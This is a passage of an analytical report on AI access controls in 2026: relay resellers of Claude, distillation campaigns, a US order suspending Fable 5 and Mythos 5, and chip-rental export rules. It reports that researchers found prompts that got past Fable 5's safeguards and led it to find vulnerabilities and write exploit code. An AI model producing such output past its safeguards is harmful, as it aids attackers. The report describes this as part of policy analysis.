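It is unclear how many operators sell the data they store. Some Chinese developers say that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers, and that the real profit comes from the logs. Qian regards systematic harvesting and sale as unverified. She found several collections of Claude's answers online with no clear source, but they could have come from somewhere other than relays. Some relays are free, and their users understand that the operator is collecting their data and avoid using them for sensitive work.

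A relay's customers often hand over their data without knowing who the operator is, while Anthropic's direct customers know which company has their data and what terms it has agreed to. Developers may accept the risk of using a relay for themselves, but the employer whose code they upload, or the people whose records are in it, may never have had a choice.

### Distillation through the same channel

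The logs have market value partly because a laboratory can train a model on them. To distil Claude, a laboratory needs a large number of Claude's answers. It can get them by sending its own questions through a relay or by buying answers that other customers have already received. If it buys them, Anthropic will have seen only those customers' ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude their own questions. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network of relays managed over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

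DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, which is not much to build a general model on. But Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write versions of politically sensitive replies that would pass Chinese censorship. A small number of exchanges may be enough for narrow tasks like these.

Because relays hide where a request comes from, Anthropic had to rely on other evidence. It says that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The match with staff profiles would be strong evidence, but the announcement includes no data that outsiders can check. The switch to a new model is weaker evidence, because many ordinary customers do the same.

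OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, but objects that the three companies broke its terms and regional rules to get the answers.

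In a June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, with 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026). That is an average of 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than a busy programmer might send. One such account would not look unusual, so Anthropic has to look for similar prompts across many of them.

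The US government has taken the companies' side. On 23 April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities. It also claims that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

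Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't available until that August and September. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but not for R1. The list for Moonshot includes a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a relay to use it. These mistakes make it harder to accept the stronger claim about the core of the companies' strategy on trust, though the main accusation could still be true and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

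The advisory recommends, but does not require, that AI companies look for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, share what they find with other model providers and cloud platforms, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. If a relay mixes a laboratory's requests with a student's, altering the answers may give the student worse ones too. An honest customer whom the company suspects by mistake would also get worse answers and might never find out why.

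### Whether stricter geofences help

Qian argues that each new check has created a business in getting around it, and that AI companies can't see the resulting use. If a student in Shanghai had his own account, Anthropic could notice a series of dangerous questions and stop him. If he uses a relay, his questions may be spread over many accounts, and closing one makes little difference to him. A terrorist could hide in the same way. The ban also makes distillers somewhat harder to detect, because it pushes ordinary developers into the same pools of accounts.

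Many of those developers might stay with the relays even if Anthropic opened its service to China, because official access would cost them five to ten times as much. But companies with confidential code would have a good reason to leave, as would anyone who wanted to be sure which model they were getting. Anthropic could then examine the remaining traffic more easily.

The argument for geofences is that they can be useful without stopping everyone. A laboratory that could open a business account would have stable service and high limits. Without one, it needs thousands of accounts, keeps losing some of them and can't fully trust the answers, which costs money and slows it down.

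There is little sign that relay prices have risen, as they should have if stricter checks had raised costs much. Qian found a price of one yuan per dollar's worth of tokens in spring 2025, before Anthropic introduced its ownership rule and identity checks, and reported the same price after both were in place. In October 2026, 안 put the price at about a tenth of the official price. Quality may have dropped, in which case customers are paying more for what they get. Generous subscriptions may also have made up for the closed accounts.

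The alleged distillation campaigns have not become smaller either. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's was more than twice the size of MiniMax's, and it took place after Anthropic had announced stronger defences. Even if all 25,000 accounts had been $200-a-month subscriptions, they would have cost $5 million a month, which a company of Alibaba's size can afford. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories. In July, after the accusation against Alibaba, he took a stronger position in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

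Qian's argument about visibility is stronger for individuals than for laboratories. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A relay hides one person's questions well, but tens of thousands of similar prompts are still noticeable. Anthropic also points out that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, though Chinese companies can rent those abroad.

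The geofence seems to have hurt students and small companies more than it has hurt the laboratories. Comparing traffic across accounts and quickly closing suspicious ones looks more useful against distillation than the geofence, and Anthropic could do both without excluding a whole country. AI companies could also narrow the gap between their subscription and API prices, which provides much of the relays' profit. But that would mean smaller allowances or higher prices for legitimate heavy subscribers in supported countries.

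## The US order to keep foreigners off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

AI companies set the limits in the last two cases, but in June 2026 the US government imposed one on Anthropic. It applied to two versions of a model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend their own software.

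On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

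Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone that day, including Americans, and kept its other models running. The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return for selected organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day.

### A licence requirement for one company

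Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. The company can apply for a licence, but it can't make the export until BIS grants it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

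According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence to send the models out of the United States, send them from one foreign country to another, pass them on within a foreign country, or release them to a foreign person inside the United States.

A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export*. US law treats it as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a company in Oregon shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its office, the law counts that as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents ("green card" holders) are not foreign persons under this rule, but people on temporary work visas are.

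The government published neither the letter of 12 June nor the one of 26 June. Bloomberg published the first on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and journalists have quoted parts of the second. The 12 June letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Freifeld, who saw the letter, reported for Reuters that Lutnick had warned of this risk in relation to China, Russia and other countries of concern.

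A risk of diversion to Russia could justify some limits on customers in other countries, but it is hard to see why it required a ban that covered all Danes and Canadians. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of these grounds against all foreign persons as unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether people who use a model over the internet receive an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that Commerce might control. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. They are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers and hardly any customers. The second is the model's answers, some of which might count as technology if they contain information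 needed to develop or use controlled items such as software for cyberattacks. That argument could cover working attack code, but not a cooking recipe. The third is access to the running model, which Commerce had to treat as an export to stop all foreign use.

BIS had taken a different view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

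Commerce's best argument may be that distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Harvard Law Review answers this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works well for ordinary users but less well for a laboratory with thousands of accounts. However, an order against distillation could have targeted laboratories.

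Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, apparently before the court had ruled.

### Why nationality is harder to check than location

Anthropic could have used internet addresses to block most connections from abroad that evening, but a connection doesn't show the user's citizenship. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its identity checks covered only some users.

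Even an identity document may not show whether the order applies to its holder. Someone with a French passport may also be an American citizen or have a green card, and an ordinary American driving licence usually doesn't prove citizenship. Many people would therefore have to show a second document, and someone would have to check it.

Small error rates also become serious at this scale. Anthropic wrote of a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If a check were wrong for one person in a thousand, it would wrongly exclude or admit 100,000 of every 100 million users. Each foreigner admitted might have put Anthropic in breach of export law, so the safest course was to admit nobody.

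A ban based on nationality should still let an American in Paris use the models, even though one based on location would not. Anthropic would need proof of her citizenship and would have to disregard her French phone number, bank card and internet address. But Lutnick's letter also restricted sending the models out of the United States. If giving someone access counts as an export, Anthropic might need a licence to send an answer to Paris, whatever the reader's nationality. Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, which suggests that it did not read the letter this way, but the shutdown meant that it never had to decide.

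A French engineer in Texas passes any location check. To apply the order to him, Anthropic would need to know both his nationality and his immigration status. The order bars him if he is on a work visa but not if he has a green card, so his eligibility can change while he is a subscriber.

The order is hard to apply to an American firm with foreign staff. TechSpot reported that Legion, for example, is based in San Jose and employs Canadians who work from Canada. As an American company, Legion would pass Anthropic's usual ownership test. To apply the order, Anthropic would have to know who was behind each login, and it would depend on Legion's staff records to find out. Legion would also have to consider what its American staff did with the models' answers, since they might paste them into a document that a Canadian colleague can open.

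An automated program has no nationality, so Anthropic would need to know who operates it, whose requests it passes on and who reads the results. For example, an American shop might run a program in Virginia that sends customers' emails to Fable 5 and returns the replies. The account and the server are both American, but a reply may go to a customer in Madrid. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that foreign staff might reach the models indirectly through such programs. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

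To Anthropic, a relay serving customers in China can look much like the shop's program. If Anthropic had admitted only verified Americans, relay operators could have tried to rent Americans' identities, as they already do with people in other countries. The relays' customers might then have kept Fable 5 while the French engineer lost it. Switching off the model prevented the relays from reselling it.

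### The reported bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true if the government learned of the bypass after approving the model.

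Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. In the company's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* relays a press report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

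These tests are good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report added little danger. They don't show what the same prompts would have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5 might have done things that Haiku could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge.

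On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

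According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter did not require one. He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's findings seem to give the order little support, though it may have reached them only after 12 June.

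### The terms of the return

Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic said the organisations were American and operated and defended critical infrastructure, but did not name them.

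Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus returned before Fable 5, the model built for the public. This makes sense as a way of controlling access, because Commerce could examine a short list of organisations and leave them to supervise their staff, which was not possible with Fable 5's users.

Before Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and Anthropic passes those to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before.

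Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing and research. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive.

Such data could make a future order less damaging, because Anthropic might be able to keep serving Americans and licensed foreigners. The data could also make the government more willing to issue one. In June Americans lost the models too, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. An order that affected only foreigners would bring less pressure from voters and American companies.

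### Users and governments abroad

Anthropic did not offer its services in China or Russia, so the foreigners who lost authorised access were mostly in countries on better terms with the United States. The British government asked the White House for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). The same article lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the institutions that lost Mythos 5, but it also describes ENISA as still in talks about access only days earlier.

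A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Euronews (2026) reported. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards, according to Grenada Chronicle. Neither had a practical way to make an American company serve Europeans in defiance of an American order. A VPN didn't help users either, because Fable 5 was also off in the United States.

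The harm to customers is hard to measure. Legion's complaint called it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in Business Today, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department*, 2026). However, a company that wants a court to act quickly has good reason to use strong language, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. CEPA, an American policy institute, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders, who lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. That is plausible for the partners who had Mythos 5, but CEPA does not say how many flaws they left unrepaired.

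Arno Schäfer, who runs the European cloud company UpCloud, told Fortune (2026) that digital sovereignty was now "a business continuity and strategic risk question". He sells an alternative to American cloud services, but he has a point. A firm in Munich could comply with Anthropic's terms and European law and still lose access in a single evening to a model it relied on.

### Whether other models filled the gap

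Some competitors used the ban in their advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business could download and run on its own computers, the day after the order. The Japanese company Sakana offered a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard these releases as responses to the order, but Z.ai can't have developed GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order can have influenced only the timing and marketing of its release.

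They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Downloadable Chinese models' share of usage rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. That period is far too long to show what Fable 5's users did in June, and no published figures seem to isolate those 18 days. The easiest substitute for most customers was probably Opus 4.8, which required no new account or contract.

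There is no evidence that resellers supplied users during the shutdown either. They could not forward requests to a model that was off, though a dishonest reseller could have sold another model under Fable's name.

### US policy after the order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary system in which companies can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. It created no licensing requirement, but after what happened to Fable 5, companies may not regard the government's requests as optional. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary system. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, before making it widely available in July.

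Commerce has since issued a general rule on remote access, but it applies to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts exports to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of controls from January 2025 that the government had never enforced. The repeal also removed the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

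The export regulations therefore no longer have a category for the weights of a model like Fable 5, and the new rule doesn't settle whether a foreigner who uses such a model receives an export. Commerce could still try to stop access with another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a technical threshold, so developers would know in advance which models might need a licence.

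## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips outside China

The November 2026 rule on chips addressed a gap that had been open for years. A Chinese company needed an American licence to buy the best chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, but it could rent the same chips in Thailand or Malaysia without one. A renter sends programs and data over a network to a data centre abroad, which runs the programs and sends back the results. The renter can train its own model this way without any American AI company seeing what it is doing.

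The United States claims authority over these chips even in other countries, because manufacturers make them with American technology. Since October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China. In November 2023 it began requiring a licence for any sale to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. So a Chinese company could not avoid the restriction by buying through a Malaysian subsidiary.

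Renting chips fell outside these rules. The advisory opinions that cast doubt on the order against Fable 5 go back to January 2009, when BIS said that export controls did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, the customer receives the results of a calculation, while the chip stays where it is. There were no controls on AI chips in 2009, but BIS kept the same view after 2022, when a Malaysian company could buy chips that a Chinese company could not buy and then rent them to the Chinese company.

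### What Tencent, Megaspeed and others rented

Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, reportedly has access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese data centre company. Malaysia hosts much more of this business. Large data centres there have become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

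BIS has not said how much computing power China gets this way. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. Its central projection for the end of 2027 is 2.8 million (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Grunewald estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

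A rule on renting chips does not directly address smuggling, which was already illegal. The research firm SemiAnalysis says in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is central to both problems. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Grunewald cites, it spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, intending to rent them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. The rental business is well documented, though *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as "suspected" of it.

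Other allegations about Megaspeed are more serious but less certain. US investigators suspect that some of its chips went to China, and the US government suspects a senior Megaspeed executive of spying for China. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with her. He resigned within days but returned by early December. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed after the executive was detained in Singapore, and the Justice Department later took over the case. EconoTimes points out that a House committee's letter about the affair does not establish that she was an intelligence asset or obtained sensitive information.

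Whether Megaspeed's purchases were lawful depends largely on who owns it. If it is really Singaporean, it could buy the chips without a licence and rent them to Alibaba. If its ultimate parent is in China, Nvidia has needed a licence to sell to it since November 2023, regardless of what Megaspeed did with the chips. Grunewald calls it "nominally Singaporean", with deep ties to China, but that is not a legal finding about its parent.

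Tencent's arrangement looks lawful on the reported facts, since Datasection is Japanese and the chips are outside China. But BIS now disputes that such arrangements are lawful in general. Its November rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". The older rule covers chips "for" a Chinese company, and BIS could argue that a data centre built around one Chinese customer bought its chips for that customer. If the older rule already covered such cases, it is hard to see why BIS needed a new one, or why its own staff were treating remote access as legal in August.

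### From the House bill to the August review

Congress tried to close the gap first. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. If it becomes law, it will settle the doubt about BIS's power over remote access. A Senate version was still pending in mid-November, when *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on the new controls.

The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed an older licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, for example, still needed a licence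 to receive the chips.

BIS said in the guidance that "bona fide operators" of existing data centres did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of it, "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that BIS had not defined "bona fide operators", so a subsidiary that had bought chips in good faith during the year when the rules were unclear could not be sure whether it qualified. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy chips and rent them to anyone.

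In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the latest American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* that BIS's enforcement staff began a review a few days later. They started two lists, one of countries with black markets that move chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for enforcement staff because this remote use is legal.

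Commerce had meanwhile shelved several draft rules, including one to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand. President Trump had also allowed Nvidia to export the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, to China. So the United States was approving some direct sales to China while its officials looked for ways to stop Chinese companies from renting chips elsewhere.

The Commerce Department did not change course willingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, former State Department official Chris McGuire told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had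 resisted "to the bitter end". McGuire was inferring Commerce's resistance from the press release, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said that Commerce stood in the way for months.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The rule has two main parts, which some news reports treated as one. The first applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that BIS uses for chips. The restriction also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. It depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data centre in Norway is covered if it rents enough chips to Alibaba. Johnson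 incorrectly describes it as a restriction on data centres *in* the embargoed countries.

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries, and it can add others.

Each part has one exemption. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Malaysia is still subject to the limit on Chinese customers. The limit on renting does not apply to *commercial recommender systems*, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* notes that systems that generate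 text, images, video or code do not qualify.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, though news reports differ on the date. BIS had made the text public on 16 November, and TechSpot wrote two days later that the rule had taken effect immediately. Chips already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

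Commerce bases the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it says allowed it to skip the usual notice and comment. The rule puts a condition on the chips themselves, so that a licence depends on who will use them. It does not make remote access itself an export, although some summaries say it does. US export law also treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer that can need a licence. BIS can therefore call it a transfer if a Malaysian data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, even though no chip moves. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

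This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because BIS already refuses exports based on how a buyer will use them. It is weaker for chips that a data centre installed and rented out years ago, since neither their use nor their user has changed. BIS may have seen this difficulty, because the rule threatens operators who miss the February deadline with "future export restrictions", which would cut off their supply of new chips. Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts at all. A court may have to decide unless the Senate passes the bill first.

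The table shows how the rule changed some typical transactions.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells advanced chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Japanese company buys 15,000 Blackwell chips to rent to a Chinese company | Apparently no licence, though BIS may disagree | Licence needed |
| A Japanese company buys 500 H100s to rent to a Chinese company, and has no other Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, unless BIS counts its other chips |
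| A Malaysian company buys chips for Malaysian customers only | No licence | Licence needed |
| An American company buys the same chips for its data centre in Malaysia | No licence | No licence, but a report |

### How many chips reach the threshold

A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives a limit of 759 H100s. For the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, TechPowerUp puts the limit at about 330.

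Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 4,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese software company. Those 600 chips have a combined score of 9.48 million, which is below the threshold. A Chinese video company then asks for 200 chips to train a film-generating model. These would add 3.16 million, bringing the total to 12.64 million.

Whether the data centre now needs a licence depends on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds the two customers' computing power together. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" with its headquarters in China, and in another to "companies". Adding the two together puts the data centre over the limit, and a careful operator would assume that this reading applies. TechPowerUp reads the rule more strictly, counting every accelerator in the building. The 4,000 chips would then score 63.2 million, and the first 600 alone would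 exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address the threshold and the counting method in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January.

Splitting the chips between two buildings would not necessarily help the operator, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and work as a single system. But if the video company wanted the 200 chips only to recommend films to its viewers, the exemption would cover them.

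Tencent's reported 15,000 chips far exceed the threshold, however it is interpreted. If they are all B200s, their combined score is roughly 540 million, or 45 times the threshold.

The limit still allows a substantial amount of training, though. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, in 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A company with 759 H100s could match that in about five months. Models have become much larger since then, so the limit probably allows research and the training of small models but makes it hard to train a leading model in a single place.

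### Whether a data centre can know its customer

The limit on renting applies only if the exporter or operator has "knowledge" that the customer is Chinese. Under US export rules, this includes being aware of a high probability that the customer is Chinese, and companies cannot avoid the limit by deliberately ignoring the evidence. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

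A data centre can vet its customers more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, which have to judge millions of accounts by phone numbers and internet addresses. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 759 H100s costs more than $13 million a year. Few customers spend that much, and the operator will normally have met them, negotiated a contract and checked that they can pay. It can also ask for company records and refuse the business if they are inadequate.

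The main difficulty is resale. A data centre operator may rent 2,000 chips to a cloud company in Singapore, which trains models for someone else. The rule covers such indirect access, but the operator sees only the cloud company, much as Anthropic sees only the relay when someone uses its models through one. The operator can require the cloud company to name its customers, but cannot easily check the list. Operators often do not look at what their customers run, and many customers would leave if operators did. This also makes the exemption for recommender systems hard to police, because chips running a recommender system can be used to train a chatbot later the same day.

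Ownership can be hard to establish too. The rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singaporean firm that belongs to a Chinese businessman personally may have no parent company, even if he runs it for customers in Beijing. BIS tells operators to check for control by "persons" in China, but does not clearly say what follows if they find it. A similar question remains open about Megaspeed.

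A Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips from each of many data centres whose operators don't know about the other rentals. But Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 data centres to rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s while staying under the threshold at each. Training a large model across many sites is also slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Answering users' questions is much easier to spread across sites. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

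The US government had already tried customer checks in a rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), which requires buyers in China that receive approved American chips to screen their own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The rule relies on Chinese companies to enforce American policy against other Chinese companies, and they have less reason to cooperate than a data centre in Johor that wants more Nvidia chips next year.

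Nvidia had started to limit rentals before the rule came out. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reported on 9 November that the company was requiring overseas partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. If the quota refers to computing capacity, the data centre with 4,000 H100s could have rented 1,960 of them to Chinese companies, more than twice what the government now allows without a licence. Morales reports that after the rule appeared, Nvidia warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

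### The case against the rule

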